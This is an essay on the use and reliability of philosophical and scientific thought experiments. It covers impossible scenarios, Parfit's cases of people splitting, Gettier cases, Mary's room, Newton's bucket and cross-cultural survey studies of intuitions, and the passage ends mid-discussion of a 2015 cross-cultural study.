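People still use impossible suppositions in proofs. *Logic will get you from A to B* (Berto 2023) gives the example of a mathematics teacher who says that if there is a largest prime, then some number is both prime and composite. Multiplying all the primes together and adding one gives a number that no prime divides, since each leaves a remainder of one, so it must be prime. But it is larger than the supposed largest prime, so it must also be composite. The teacher doesn't believe that any number is both, but uses the contradiction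 to show that there is no largest prime, much as Lucretius tried to show that space has no edge.

Some philosophers want to use impossible scenarios as counterexamples. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that we already distinguish true claims about impossibilities from false ones. If two and two made five, an accurate calculator would show five, and it seems plainly wrong to say it would show six. Many theists hold that God could not have failed to exist, and also that without God there would have been no universe. They would deny that the universe would have been just the same without God, although the standard theory counts both claims about what would have happened without God as true.

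The paper's best example is the utility monster, which Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gets so much more happiness out of everything than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give it all they own. If somebody proved that no such creature is possible, utilitarians would never have to give it anything, but most people who find the objection convincing would not withdraw it. They think that utilitarianism gives the wrong reason for handing things over, and that the reason is wrong whether or not the monster could exist.

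The paper accepts two limits on the method. The scenario must not simply deny the theory under attack, since imagining a square circle doesn't refute the claim that square circles are impossible. And outright contradictions may be useless even if metaphysical impossibilities are useful. But the paper also proposes "deontology monsters", creatures with a moral duty to lie or violate people's rights, and suggests that they would threaten any theory built on general moral principles.

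That goes too far. Nozick describes how much happiness the utility monster gets and leaves the reader to decide what we owe it. The description of a deontology monster already includes the moral verdict, so someone who believes violating rights is always wrong can reject that verdict.

Critics of utilitarianism can often avoid the dispute over whether a utility monster is possible by using a less extreme case. A person who got ten times as much happiness from food as anyone else would be possible. In a famine, utilitarianism might still favour feeding that person first, and readers may object to that too.

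### Cooper's test

People often assume a scenario is possible because they can picture it. This is weak evidence, since anyone can picture a fire-breathing dragon. Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, proposes a stricter test in which the reader has to work out the scenario's consequences and see whether they form a consistent model.

A thought experiment must work out the consequences of its scenario that bear on the question. Someone who daydreams about being Prime Minister can order longer university vacations without considering what would follow. In a thought experiment, the same person has to say whether courses would become shorter or degrees longer, and how the cost per student would change. They can ignore consequences that don't bear on the question, as Einstein could ignore his shoes burning up when he asked what he would see if he ran alongside a beam of light.

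Cooper concludes that the scenario is possible if the relevant consequences fit together, and impossible if they lead to a contradiction or if repeated attempts fail to make the parts fit. The kind of possibility depends on what the reader kept fixed. A model that obeys all the actual laws of physics shows that the scenario is physically possible, whereas one that suspends some of them shows only that it is logically possible.

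The result is only as reliable as the reader's knowledge. Somebody in 1700 could have built an apparently consistent model of water without hydrogen. Cooper accepts that people can miss an inconsistency, as viewers do at first with M. C. Escher's drawings of impossible buildings, or see one that isn't there, as Lucretius did in the idea of finite space. She thinks mistakes are more likely when the reader relies on unwritten rules of thumb, and when the concepts are vague, as "person" is.

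Cooper's example of a scenario that fails comes from Bernard Williams, who asks what would happen if people split like amoebas. If they split down the middle, each half would have one arm and one leg and would fall over, and its organs would fall out unless skin grew over the wound at once. If they split into two small but complete people, they would first have to sprout an extra head and extra limbs. Cooper finds the biology too complicated and gruesome to work out, so she thinks we cannot say what would happen.

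### Wilkes and Parfit on people who split

The British philosopher Kathleen Wilkes attacked scenarios of this kind in a 1988 book. She wanted philosophers "to use science fact rather than science fiction or fantasy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and thought that imagined cases of people splitting or merging were especially misleading.

One of Wilkes's two main arguments is about what a scenario leaves out. A verdict on people who split depends on background facts that we aren't given, such as whether everybody splits and how often. A chemist can say which missing facts matter in a scenario about gold, because gold is a natural kind, a class of things with its own place in the laws of nature. She held that persons are not a natural kind, so there may be no way to say, even in principle, which missing facts matter in a scenario about them.

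Her other argument is that the laws about human beings depend on one another, so we cannot remove one and keep the rest. For example, people usually see things under some description, so a full theory of human perception would have to include part of a theory of language. Human beings, unlike persons, are a natural kind, and Wilkes thought that the laws about them taken together rule out splitting. She also rejected scenarios in which animals or computers are persons.

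Parfit's best-known case of division is surgical, although writers often associate the amoebas with him. Some people have survived with only one working hemisphere of the brain, so it seems that a man could survive if surgeons moved one of his hemispheres into a new body and destroyed the other. Now suppose that they move each hemisphere into a different body and both operations succeed. The two resulting people have equally good claims to be the original man, but they cannot both be him, since they are two people. Cooper's objection to the amoebas does not apply to this case, because nobody has to grow a second head.

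Parfit's main defence was that his critics had misunderstood what his scenarios were for. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he quotes a complaint by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine wrote that asking what being the same person requires in circumstances that have never arisen suggests that our words have more logical force than our past needs have given them. Parfit replied that this would be a good objection if we had no reaction to such cases, but that we do, and our reactions show what we believe about ourselves, not what our words mean.

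Most of the reactions he had in mind are to the Teletransporter, a machine that scans a traveller's brain and body, destroys them, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. Some readers think this is a fast way to travel, and others think the traveller dies. In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart. He can talk to his replica by video link and learns that he will die within days. Now it seems clear that the replica is someone else, and most readers think the man on Earth is about to lose everything that matters, even though the replica will love his wife and finish his book.

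In a third version, only some of the cells are replaced, and the proportion varies from case to case between none and all. Most people feel that in every case there must be a definite answer to whether the person who wakes up is the original. Parfit used this reaction to show that we believe our survival is a "further fact", beyond the physical and psychological connections between earlier and later stages of a life. He then argued that there is no such fact.

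Parfit conceded to his critics that if we imagine away the natural facts our concepts rely on, asking what we would say may be pointless, since the concepts may no longer apply. He had doubts about his own case of two people merging into one, and said this was why he discussed it only briefly.

Parfit also had evidence from real patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the fibres that connect the two hemispheres. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* retells the case of one such patient, who held a pipe, out of sight, in his left hand and had to write with that hand what it was. He slowly wrote P and I. Then the writing sped up, the I became an E, and the word came out as PENCIL, apparently because the left hemisphere had guessed from the first letters and interfered. The right hemisphere then regained control, crossed out the last five letters and drew a rough picture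 of a pipe. Parfit concluded that such patients have two separate streams of consciousness. He wrote that "What is a fact must be possible," so if he is right about these patients, nobody can object that a divided mind is impossible.

Parfit's defence is convincing if the aim is to find out what people believe about their own survival, because they only need to understand the scenario and react to it. The way he tells the story could still affect their reactions. In a discussion of Parfit's views, Robin Attfield objected that the opening story assumes that the traveller and the replica are the same person. The narrator says "I" on Earth and goes on saying it on Mars. To show that the beliefs are false, Parfit needs more than reactions, and he says himself that whether they are false is partly a matter of observable fact. For this, the patients with divided brains matter more than the machine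 does.

### Breaking a law of nature

Wilkes also insisted that a thought experiment must not violate the known laws of nature. This requirement is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that we can learn a great deal by asking, for example, what would have happened after the big bang if gravity had followed an inverse-cube law instead of an inverse-square law.

Imagining a different law of gravity can show that stable planetary systems depend on a feature of the real law that we might otherwise take for granted. A planet speeds up as it moves closer to its star, and if the distance halves, the force needed to hold it in a circle becomes eight times as strong. Under the real law, gravity becomes only four times as strong, so the planet swings back out. Under an inverse-cube law, gravity would also become eight times as strong, and nothing would push the planet back. A planet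 nudged slightly inwards by a passing body would keep drifting towards its star, and one nudged outwards would drift away.

To defend scenarios that break the laws of nature, Cooper compares them with computer simulations. Physicists use computers to model how the universe would develop if gravity were stronger or weaker. She asks why we should trust the computer but not a person who does the same thing in their head, at least in simple cases.

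One answer is that the programmer has to write down every law the computer uses. The planetary calculation works because we can change the law of gravity, keep Newton's laws of motion, and state both exactly. Nobody can do that with a person who splits in two, because much of what we know about people is not in the form of laws. Wilkes was wrong to ban every scenario that breaks a law of nature, but her point about laws that depend on one another is a good reason to be cautious about the cases she cared about most.

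### Outlandish cases in ethics

In ethics, critics usually object that a strange case, even if possible, is irrelevant or that nobody can judge it well. Elster (2011) examines both objections in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*

According to the first argument, moral principles guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds have no bearing on them. Elster thinks this argument has an important flaw. Two principles can agree about every real case and still give different reasons. Suppose one person thinks slavery is wrong because it makes slaves miserable, and another thinks it is wrong because nobody may own a human being. They will agree about every slave society in history. To find out which reason we accept, we may have to imagine contented slaves.

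The second argument is that we learned to make moral judgements in ordinary situations and cannot rely on them elsewhere. Elster finds this plausible, but he blames our imagination rather than our moral competence. We could judge an outlandish case correctly if we managed to imagine it, but we often imagine something else. The utility monster is probably an example. Nobody knows what it would be like to be a million times happier than other people, so a reader is likely to picture a greedy giant and disapprove of the greed. If Elster is right, a fuller description or a less extreme case may help, though neither would if our moral competence were at fault.

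The English utilitarian R. M. Hare had a more sweeping reply to strange counterexamples. He distinguished everyday moral rules, such as the rule against slavery, from the critical thinking we use to choose them. We choose rules that work well in the conditions people actually meet, and we bring children up to feel strongly about them. Hare imagined an island where well-treated slaves live better than the free but wretched people on the next island. He did not think this case counted against the rule, because real slave owners abuse their power, and so people who condemn slavery without exception will do better than people who stop to calculate. In his view, we are horrified by the imagined island because we have learned a good rule, and our horror is little evidence of whether slavery there would be wrong.

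This defence protects everyday rules, which nobody devised for such an island. It protects utilitarianism less, because utilitarianism is supposed to hold in every possible case. Hare accepted that a utilitarian would have to prefer the island with slaves if the facts were as he described them. If our feelings about strange cases are not evidence, utilitarians also cannot appeal to those feelings when they attack rival theories.

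The philosopher John Davis has also objected to using imaginary cases as proof in ethics, and proposed limits on them. In a reply, Suzuki welcomes the caution but thinks the limits go too far. He thinks that even a case that is only metaphysically possible can test a moral principle, and that we can often know what would happen in a scenario despite its unrealistic assumptions. He also thinks that without such cases it is hard to choose between rival theories that agree about ordinary cases, or to find out whether a natural property matters morally. Frances Kamm, for example, tests the moral importance of distance by imagining someone with arms long enough to reach a child drowning far away. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) likewise defends short, wholly invented cases against the idea that philosophers should stick to real ones.

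Suzuki's list also includes drawing a conclusion about a real problem from a merely possible case. This needs more care than the others, because the real problem may differ from the case in a way that changes the verdict.

### Dennett's rule of thumb

Quotewise attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the remark that the usefulness of a thought experiment is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from ...". This rule covers science as well as ethics. Taken literally, it means that doubling a scenario's departure from reality halves its usefulness, which nobody can measure. The rule may still be useful as a rough warning.

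Some thought experiments in physics work even though their scenarios are unrealistic. Galileo imagined a ball rolling down one side of a frictionless U-shaped track and climbing to the same height on the other side. If the far side slopes more gently, the ball has to travel further to reach that height. If the far side is flat, the ball never reaches it and rolls on forever. No real track is free of friction, but this doesn't undermine the conclusion, because real tracks get closer to the imagined one as people make them smoother. As Cooper points out, this is much like extending a line on a graph beyond the last measurement. Removing friction from a story about someone walking to work would be different, because walking depends on friction.

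So the size of the departure from reality matters less than whether it affects something the conclusion depends on. An inverse-cube law of gravity would change the whole universe, but we can work out its effect on planets in a few lines.

How far a thought experiment is from experience is a better guide to whether it will mislead than how far it is from the laws of nature. Norton's example of the rod passing through the slot obeys every law of physics but still misleads almost everyone. Research on infants suggests one reason. In an experiment that Boardman and Schoonen describe, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon showed six- and eight-month-old infants a car that rolled down a ramp and passed behind a screen. The infants were surprised when the car seemed to have gone through a block on the track.

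Boardman and Schoonen argue that our imagination follows the same expectations. Someone who has locked her keys in her car and has a flight to catch will imagine taking a taxi, a train or a bicycle, but not reaching through the closed door. This makes imagination a good guide to what is possible in everyday life, which is all they claim. There is no reason to expect it to be as reliable for objects moving at close to the speed of light.

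Dennett's warning about Swampman fits this version of the rule. Donald Davidson's Swampman is an exact physical copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The scenario is extremely improbable, but it doesn't obviously break any law of nature. According to Big Think, Dennett warns that we should not be quick to trust our intuitions about something so remote from anything we have encountered.

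### What each use requires

*The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments* (Walsh 2020) argues that a scenario's strangeness is never enough to rule it out, and that whether to admit it depends on its role in the argument.

One possible case, like Simmel's wheels, is enough to refute a claim about all cases. If someone says that imprisonment must be bad for any prisoner, we can reply by imagining people who enjoy it. But those people are irrelevant to whether a government may lock up real citizens without trial, because real citizens don't enjoy imprisonment.

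Walsh's main example begins with a case of Parfit's. A fourteen-year-old girl has a baby and gives it a poor start in life, though its life is still worth living. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child. She therefore seems not to have harmed this one, since it could not have had a better start. But if women could pause a pregnancy, as kangaroos can, the girl could have had the same child later, and we might well say that she harmed it by not waiting.

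The kangaroo case shows that a child born later would not necessarily be a different child. Walsh denies that it shows the actual girl harmed her child, because she had no way to delay her pregnancy. To judge whether someone harmed another person and is to blame, we have to compare what they did with what they could have done. Parfit wrote that "even an impossibility may provide a test for our moral principles", but his argument about the girl works only if we exclude the kangaroo case.

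Walsh applies the distinction less convincingly to a case by Michael Tooley. Some opponents of abortion argue that it is wrong to kill a fetus because it could become a person. Tooley imagined a chemical that would give a kitten the mind of an adult human. He argued that if potential is what matters, then once the chemical existed it would be seriously wrong to kill a kitten instead of injecting it. Walsh objects that no such chemical exists, so killing a kitten in our world is not the same as killing a fetus. But Tooley was arguing against a general principle about potential persons, and Walsh's own standard allows strange cases as objections to such principles. Defenders of the principle would do better to argue that a fetus develops by itself, while a kitten would need an injection.

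A scenario used to support practical advice must resemble the situations in which people will follow that advice. It may include an unlikely device, as long as the rest of life stays familiar. An answer on the website AskPhilosophers describes a machine that can save distant children. We can imagine such a machine in the world as it is, and learn something about what people in rich countries owe to real children. The ticking bomb scenario, which people often cite in debates about torture, has to meet this standard because its defenders use it to recommend a policy.

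Walsh ends with a man called Jim, who is arguing about whether a pregnant woman should have more say than the father over whether the pregnancy continues. Jim imagines a world in which fetuses grow in incubators, and says that neither parent there would have a stronger claim. He may well be right about that world, but it does not follow that women should have no greater say now, when the fetus grows inside one of the parents. If such incubators came into use, Jim's argument would apply to the couples who used them.

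## Missing details and stories that support opposite conclusions

A scenario can be possible, even ordinary, and still leave out a fact that the verdict depends on. This fault is called under-description. Every scenario leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. For example, Foot did not name the workmen on the tracks, but their names don't affect the verdict. An omission misleads when it does affect the verdict and readers fill it in differently, because they then judge different cases while believing they are discussing the same one.

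### An experiment that readers cannot repeat

In 2016 the philosopher James Wilson compared thought experiments in ethics with controlled trials in medicine. In a trial, researchers give one group of patients a new drug and another a dummy pill, assigning patients at random so that the groups are otherwise alike. If the patients who took the drug were also ten years younger, nobody could tell whether the drug or their youth had helped them. The trial would lack internal validity, because it would not show what the drug did even for the people who took part. A trial has external validity if its result also holds for other patients.

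An imagined case has internal validity to the extent that it lets readers reach a clear, unbiased verdict on the point being tested. A good trial is also repeatable, so a second team can run the same trial by following the written instructions. In a thought experiment, the text serves as the instructions and each reader runs the experiment, so readers who fill in the story differently are running different experiments.

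One of Wilson's examples comes from Robert Nozick. You are at the bottom of a deep well, and somebody throws an innocent man down it. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die, but you have a ray gun that can disintegrate him on the way down. May you fire? Nozick wanted to know what we may do to a person who threatens our life without attacking us. Readers have to work out for themselves whether you have room to step aside, how you could tell, looking up a dark shaft, which of you the fall would kill, and why you are down a well with a ray gun. A reader who imagines you as a kidnap victim who found the gun in the mud may be more lenient than one who imagines you as a gunman lying in wait.

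The other example is the long-armed rescuer from Kamm's test of distance, who stands at one end of India while the child is drowning at the other. It is hard to know what sort of body the rescuer has. Signals travel along our fastest nerves at roughly 100 metres per second, so one would take about eight hours to cover 3,000 kilometres, and the child would drown long before the rescuer's fingers moved.

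An obvious reply is that these complaints are uncharitable, since Kamm plainly meant arms that work, and Nozick plainly meant that you cannot step aside and that you know what the fall will do. We fill in unstated details like these every day. In *Tales of Similarity and Imagination*, Schoonen (2020) describes someone who arrives late at a meeting and explains that the email about it went to a spam folder. The others conclude that the latecomer did not know about the meeting, although the latecomer has not ruled out hearing about it from a colleague.

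If we read Kamm's story charitably, we can ignore questions about the nerves of the woman with long arms, because nothing Kamm wanted to test depends on them. A charitable reading is less helpful for working out why we judge the case as we do. Suppose we judge that the woman is just as obligated to save the child as she would be if she were standing beside the pond. We might think so because distance makes no moral difference, or because a child within her reach doesn't count as far away. Kamm can tell us what she meant by the story, but she can't tell us which of these reasons explains our judgment.

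Readers also need to know what a case is for to interpret it charitably, and even experts can get this wrong. When Niels Bohr answered Einstein's case of the clock in a box, he took it as an attack on the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's energy and the time it left the box. Bokulich and Frappier, in *On the Identity of Thought Experiments*, cite a 1931 letter to Bohr in which the physicist Paul Ehrenfest said that Einstein had long since stopped doubting the principle and had invented the box for "a totally different purpose".

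The historian Don Howard thinks Einstein wanted to show that quantum mechanics was incomplete. If he is right, Bohr refuted a different argument. In Howard's version, a particle of light leaves the box, and once it is far away we choose whether to weigh the box or read the clock. The theory then describes the distant particle differently depending on our choice, although no signal from us could have reached it.

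### Smith, Jones and the Ford

The most careful work on missing details concerns Gettier cases, named after the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. In 1963 he attacked the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which says that you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have good reason to believe it. *Thought Experiments, Formalization, and Disagreement* (Häggqvist 2017) uses the philosopher Anna-Sara Malmgren's version of a Gettier case.

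Smith sees his colleague Jones drive to work in a Ford, and remembers that Jones has always driven one. He concludes that Jones owns a Ford, and therefore that someone in the office owns a Ford. But a thief has taken Jones's Ford, and the car Smith saw is a rental. Another colleague, Brown, does own a Ford, so Smith's belief that someone in the office owns one is true, and he has good reason for it. Yet he does not seem to know it, because his reasons are all about Jones, and the belief is true only because Brown owns a Ford.

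Philosophers accepted Gettier's refutation "almost overnight", as Timothy Williamson put it, though surveys have since found some people who disagree with the verdict. But the text allows at least two other versions of the story. In one, Brown has shown Smith the papers for his own Ford. Smith then knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, and his mistake about Jones does not matter. In the other, Smith has good reason to think that he hallucinates people driving Fords and misremembers what they used to drive. He should not trust his eyes or his memory, so his belief is not justified. Every sentence of the original story is true in both versions, and neither is a counterexample to the theory.

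An author could rule out both versions by adding a line or two, but other versions would always remain. The author also cannot stipulate that Smith does not know, because readers are supposed to reach that verdict themselves.

Hardly anyone reads the story in either of these odd ways. The puzzle is what argument we accept when we accept the refutation, since it can't be that everyone who fits the description lacks knowledge. Williamson's answer is roughly this:

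1. Someone could be in the position that the story describes.
2. If someone were, then anyone in that position would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. Therefore justified true belief without knowledge is possible.

Line 2 is a counterfactual, so only the closest situations in which the story is true count. Williamson relies on this to deal with missing details, saying in a passage that Schoonen quotes that we "leave the world to fill in the details of the story". But suppose that a real person somewhere fits the description word for word and also has reason to think that she hallucinates Fords. No situation is closer to the real world than the real world itself, so she would make line 2 false and undermine our verdict on Smith, even if we had never heard of her. Williamson accepts this, and says that if we discovered such a person we should admit our mistake and add a stipulation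 to exclude her.

Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis find that answer hard to believe. They treat the text as fiction, which readers fill in as they would any other story, assuming that Smith is sane and that Brown has not shown him any papers. Their version of line 2 is that in every possible situation where the filled-in story is true, somebody has a justified true belief without knowledge. The hallucinating stranger does not make this false, because Smith is still an example.

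This proposal's weakness is that it relies on readers' habits. Williamson replies that in a world where people normally had many independent sources for each of their beliefs, the same text might tell a story in which Smith knows. Malmgren objects that a consistent story, such as one about time travel, can still describe something that could not happen. The argument requires the story to be possible, and filling in the details the usual way does not guarantee that.

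Malmgren's own version has one premise, that someone could be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. A single good example makes this true, so the odd versions no longer matter. This is the neatest of the three answers, but Schoonen has a strong objection to it. A reader could understand the story as Malmgren intended and still insist that Smith knows. On Malmgren's account, this reader is claiming that someone could be in Smith's position and know. Both claims can be true, since the bare description allows both versions. Malmgren and the reader would therefore not be disagreeing, although they obviously are.

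Häggqvist thinks the stranger causes trouble only because Williamson replaces Smith with anyone who fits the description. When a measurement refutes a theory in physics, other events that fit the measurement's description are irrelevant. Häggqvist would therefore keep the name and say that if Smith were in this position, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge.

This rules out strangers but not oddities in Smith himself. In another Gettier case, Smith reads the time from a clock at 8:28 and gets it right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. If Smith already knew when it had stopped, he would know the time after all. Häggqvist thinks that situations in which he knew this are further from the real world than those in which he did not. If they are not, our verdict that Smith doesn't know the time is wrong. Häggqvist would not find that strange,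 since people make mistakes about imagined cases as they do about real ones.

Gettier cases are also unusual in that almost no professional philosopher disputes them. Critics of other thought experiments sometimes accept the scenario and the verdict but deny that the theory was meant to cover such a situation. Häggqvist objects that none of the three proposals allows this reply, because each treats the theory as a claim about every possible situation. He points out that Thomson never suggests that the views she attacked with the violinist and the trolley applied that broadly.

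Missing details can also affect how critics reply. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle concludes that running a computer program is not enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the man, or the whole room, would understand Chinese. Daniel Dennett replies that one version of the scenario is impossible, because nobody working that way could answer fast enough. Häggqvist observes that critics move back and forth between these replies, partly because different versions of the case prompt different replies.

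Schoonen distinguishes misunderstanding a story from disagreeing about it, which is more useful in practice than any of the formal proposals. When someone says that Smith does know, we should ask why. If they imagined that Brown had talked about his car, they have misunderstood the story, and we can correct them and ask again. If they filled in the story as its author intended and still think that Smith knows, the disagreement is real. Schoonen therefore thinks that the argument should start from the story as its author meant it to be completed. He admits that it is hard to explain how an author conveys the intended details to a reader, but regards this as a general problem about conversation, since people also understand the latecomer's excuse about the spam folder without being able to explain how.

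### Mary and the blue banana

Authors and critics can also fill in the missing details of the same case in ways that support opposite conclusions. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision but has spent her whole life in black and white surroundings. One day she sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical and that physicalism is false.

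Dennett changed the tomato to a bright blue banana. In his version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Mary complains that somebody is playing a trick on her, because bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She can tell it is blue because she knows everything physical about colour perception, including how blue things affect people. Dennett concludes that she learns nothing new when she first sees colours, so the case does not count against physicalism.

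The two stories agree on everything Jackson stipulated. They differ over what someone who knew every physical fact could work out, which Jackson left to the reader. We have no experience of such a person. The encyclopedia notes that readers resist Dennett's conclusion more than Jackson's, but this may only be because a very well-informed scientist is easier to picture than one who knows everything.

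### Newton's bucket and Mach's thick walls

Newton's bucket is an unusual thought experiment because anyone can carry it out, and Newton wrote that he had. When a bucket of water hanging from a tightly twisted rope is released, the bucket spins at first while the water stays still with a flat surface. The water gradually picks up the motion and climbs the sides, until it is turning with the bucket and its surface is hollow. The surface is therefore flat when the water is moving most relative to the bucket, and hollow when it is not moving relative to the bucket. Newton concluded that rotation relative to absolute space, which exists independently of anything in it, makes the surface hollow.

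Ernst Mach accepted what Newton had seen but rejected his conclusion. In an 1883 reply quoted in *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets* (Staley, 2013), he argued that the experiment shows only that rotation relative to the sides of the bucket has no noticeable effect. He attributed the water's hollow surface to its rotation relative to the Earth and the stars. He added that "No one is competent to say" what would happen if the bucket's sides were several leagues thick.

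The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a bolder version, in which Mach claims that the water would climb the walls of a stationary bucket if a massive ring turned around it. Neither the passage that Staley quotes nor another English translation from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science makes this prediction. Mach's caution makes his criticism harder to answer, because to undermine Newton's argument he only has to point out that Newton does not know what would happen in a bucket with enormous walls, and that a real bucket is far too light to settle whether rotation relative to a large mass matters.

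Newton's other scenario, two spheres joined by a cord in otherwise empty space, cannot be tried. He argued that tension in the cord would show that the spheres were rotating. Someone who thinks that the stars cause such effects will agree with Newton about what the water in the bucket does, but not that there would be any tension in the cord.

### Two signs of a poor thought experiment

Peijnenburg and Atkinson proposed in 2003 that a thought experiment is poor if people draw contradictory conclusions from it, or if its conclusion begs the question. An argument begs the question when only someone who already accepts its conclusion has reason to accept its premises. They thought most philosophical thought experiments are poor, as are some scientific ones, though not Galileo's falling stones. Their examples of poor ones include Mary, Chalmers's zombies and Newton's bucket. They treat the bucket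 as essentially the same as one of Einstein's thought experiments. Einstein imagined two bodies of fluid, one a perfect sphere and the other bulging in the middle, and asked why they differ. Newton would have said that the second is rotating in absolute space, whereas Einstein attributed the bulge to the other matter in the universe.

Cohnitz (2004), in *When are Discussions of Thought Experiments Poor Ones?*, replied that they had misdescribed both philosophy and the history of physics. In a later version of his reply, he argued that Newton and Einstein agree about what happens in the imagined case and disagree only about the best explanation. Scientists have the same problem with real experiments when two theories fit the results equally well. He argued similarly that everyone has the intuition that Mary learns something and can conceive of zombies, but that philosophers disagree about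 what follows.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson answered that the two explanations of the bucket are empty, because neither has observable consequences. Einstein tried to build the idea that distant matter causes these effects into general relativity, and later admitted that he had failed. But their objection is to the explanations, and it does not show that anything is wrong with the thought experiment. It also seems too harsh on Mach, whose question about thick walls has a physical answer. According to general relativity, a very massive rotating shell slightly drags the space inside it around, so thick enough walls would have some effect on the water.

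The bucket also proved useful. Staley writes that for many years one of Einstein's main requirements for his new theory of gravitation was that it explain inertia by the masses of the universe. Bokulich and Frappier suggest that gaps in a scenario may help make thought experiments fruitful in research. So when people draw opposite conclusions from a case, it proves neither, but it may still raise a good question.

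Peijnenburg and Atkinson's answer about Mary is weak. They say that if some philosophers think a conclusion follows from an intuition and others think the opposite follows, they must disagree about the intuition itself. But people can share an intuition and disagree about what follows from it, just as two doctors can agree that a patient has a fever and disagree about whether she has an infection. A better answer would have been that Cohnitz is wrong about the facts, since Dennett denies that Mary learns anything.

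The Mary case also shows how a missing detail can lead to begging the question. To judge the case, we have to decide whether knowing every physical fact would include knowing what red looks like. Physicalists may say that it would, but their opponents will disagree. Reading Jackson charitably does not help, because his story was supposed to answer this question.

### Changing one detail at a time

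Dennett recommends a check that he credits to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which is to vary each detail of a scenario and see whether we still reach the same verdict. If the verdict changes when we alter a detail that should not matter, it probably depends on something other than the point being tested. For instance, if we would allow someone at the bottom of Nozick's well to use a ray gun but not a spear, we may be reacting to the mess the spear would make.

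Mach already thought that variation was the basic method of all experiments, including imagined ones. In *Integrative design for thought-experiments*, Dohrn and Mezzadri (2024) want to borrow a newer method from the social sciences, in which researchers map out the many ways of setting up an experiment and test a range of them instead of just one.

Some details ought to change the result. Bokulich and Frappier describe two rockets at rest, 100 metres apart and joined by a 100-metre thread. Both fire at the same moment and accelerate in the same way to four-fifths of the speed of light. To someone who stays behind, the rockets are still 100 metres apart. But at that speed a 100-metre thread shrinks to 60 metres, so it can't span the gap and breaks.

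Changing the colour of the rockets makes no difference to whether the thread breaks. But if the crews adjust their engines so that the distance between them, as they measure it, stays at 100 metres, the thread survives. The result depends on the timing, as it should. John Bell later found that the thread in the original case also breaks under an older theory, in which light travels through a medium called the aether.

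Verdicts about Mary are less stable when the details change. They stay the same if we replace the tomato with a red square, or the black and white room with a pair of goggles, as they should. But Dennett's blue banana changes some people's verdict, although the choice of colour should not matter. This is because Dennett also changes the question. Jackson asked whether seeing a colour would be new to Mary, while Dennett asks whether she could tell which colour she was seeing. She might recognise blue from reactions that her science had taught her to expect in herself, and still find the experience new. So the banana does not show that she learns nothing, but it does show that most of us had not considered how much she could work out.

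The most revealing detail to change is how much Mary knows. If she has read only one book about colour, everyone agrees that she learns something when she first sees a red tomato, and physicalists can accept this. We can then give her a degree, then all of today's neuroscience, and finally every physical fact. Most people say she learns something in every version, although Jackson's argument depends entirely on the last one. Their verdict may stay the same because, as Jackson thought, no amount of physical knowledge would tell her what seeing red is like. But it would also stay the same if readers kept picturing the woman with the degree instead of someone who knows every physical fact.

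We can also change what Mary learns. Suppose she knows all the physics and physiology of cycling but has never been on a bicycle. When she learns to ride one, she gains a skill, and nobody concludes that there are non-physical facts about bicycles. Some physicalists say that when she sees the tomato, she likewise gains the ability to recognise and imagine red without learning a new fact. Jackson's argument requires her to learn a fact, but we can agree that she "learns something" without settling whether it is a fact.

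## Whether the verdict can be trusted

Readers who understand a scenario in the same way can still reach different verdicts on it. Their answers may depend on where they grew up, which case they read just before, or how the scenario is worded. None of these factors bears on whether Smith knows that someone in his office owns a Ford. Since about 2000, psychologists and experimental philosophers, who use surveys to test claims about intuitions, have tried to find out how much these factors influence verdicts.

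### Knowledge in New Jersey and elsewhere

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave a Gettier case to students at Rutgers University. In the case, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was recently stolen, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to decide whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

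Of 66 Western students, 49 agreed with most philosophers that Bob only believes it. But 13 of 23 East Asian students said that he knows it, as did 14 of 23 students whose families came from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. The researchers had expected the East Asian result because earlier work suggested that East Asians are more inclined to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes, and Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge.

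They found another difference with the "Truetemp" case. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his guesses about the temperature are always right, although he is unaware of the change. About a third of the Western students said he knows that it is 71 degrees in his room, compared with 3 of 25 East Asians. In a version where scientists sent by his community's elders rewire his brain, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

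Some groups may have used "know" loosely, to mean feeling sure. To check this, the researchers described a man who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and is right about half the time. Almost everyone in every group denied that he knows how the coin will land. The paper ends by suggesting that we ask philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions whose intuitions they mean.

These groups were small. If two of the thirteen East Asian students in the majority had changed their answers about Bob, the majority would have gone the other way. Even if opinion in the wider population were evenly split, a given answer would get thirteen or more of 23 votes by chance about one time in three. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated studies, lists one attempt to repeat the work. In that 2015 study, Kim and Yuan found no cultural difference in the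 car case.

Stich himself then helped run larger studies. For *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife is late home, so he phones the local hospitals. One has admitted a woman with her name, and he rushes out to drive there. That patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital after a heart attack. When Paul rushed out, did he know that his wife was in hospital?

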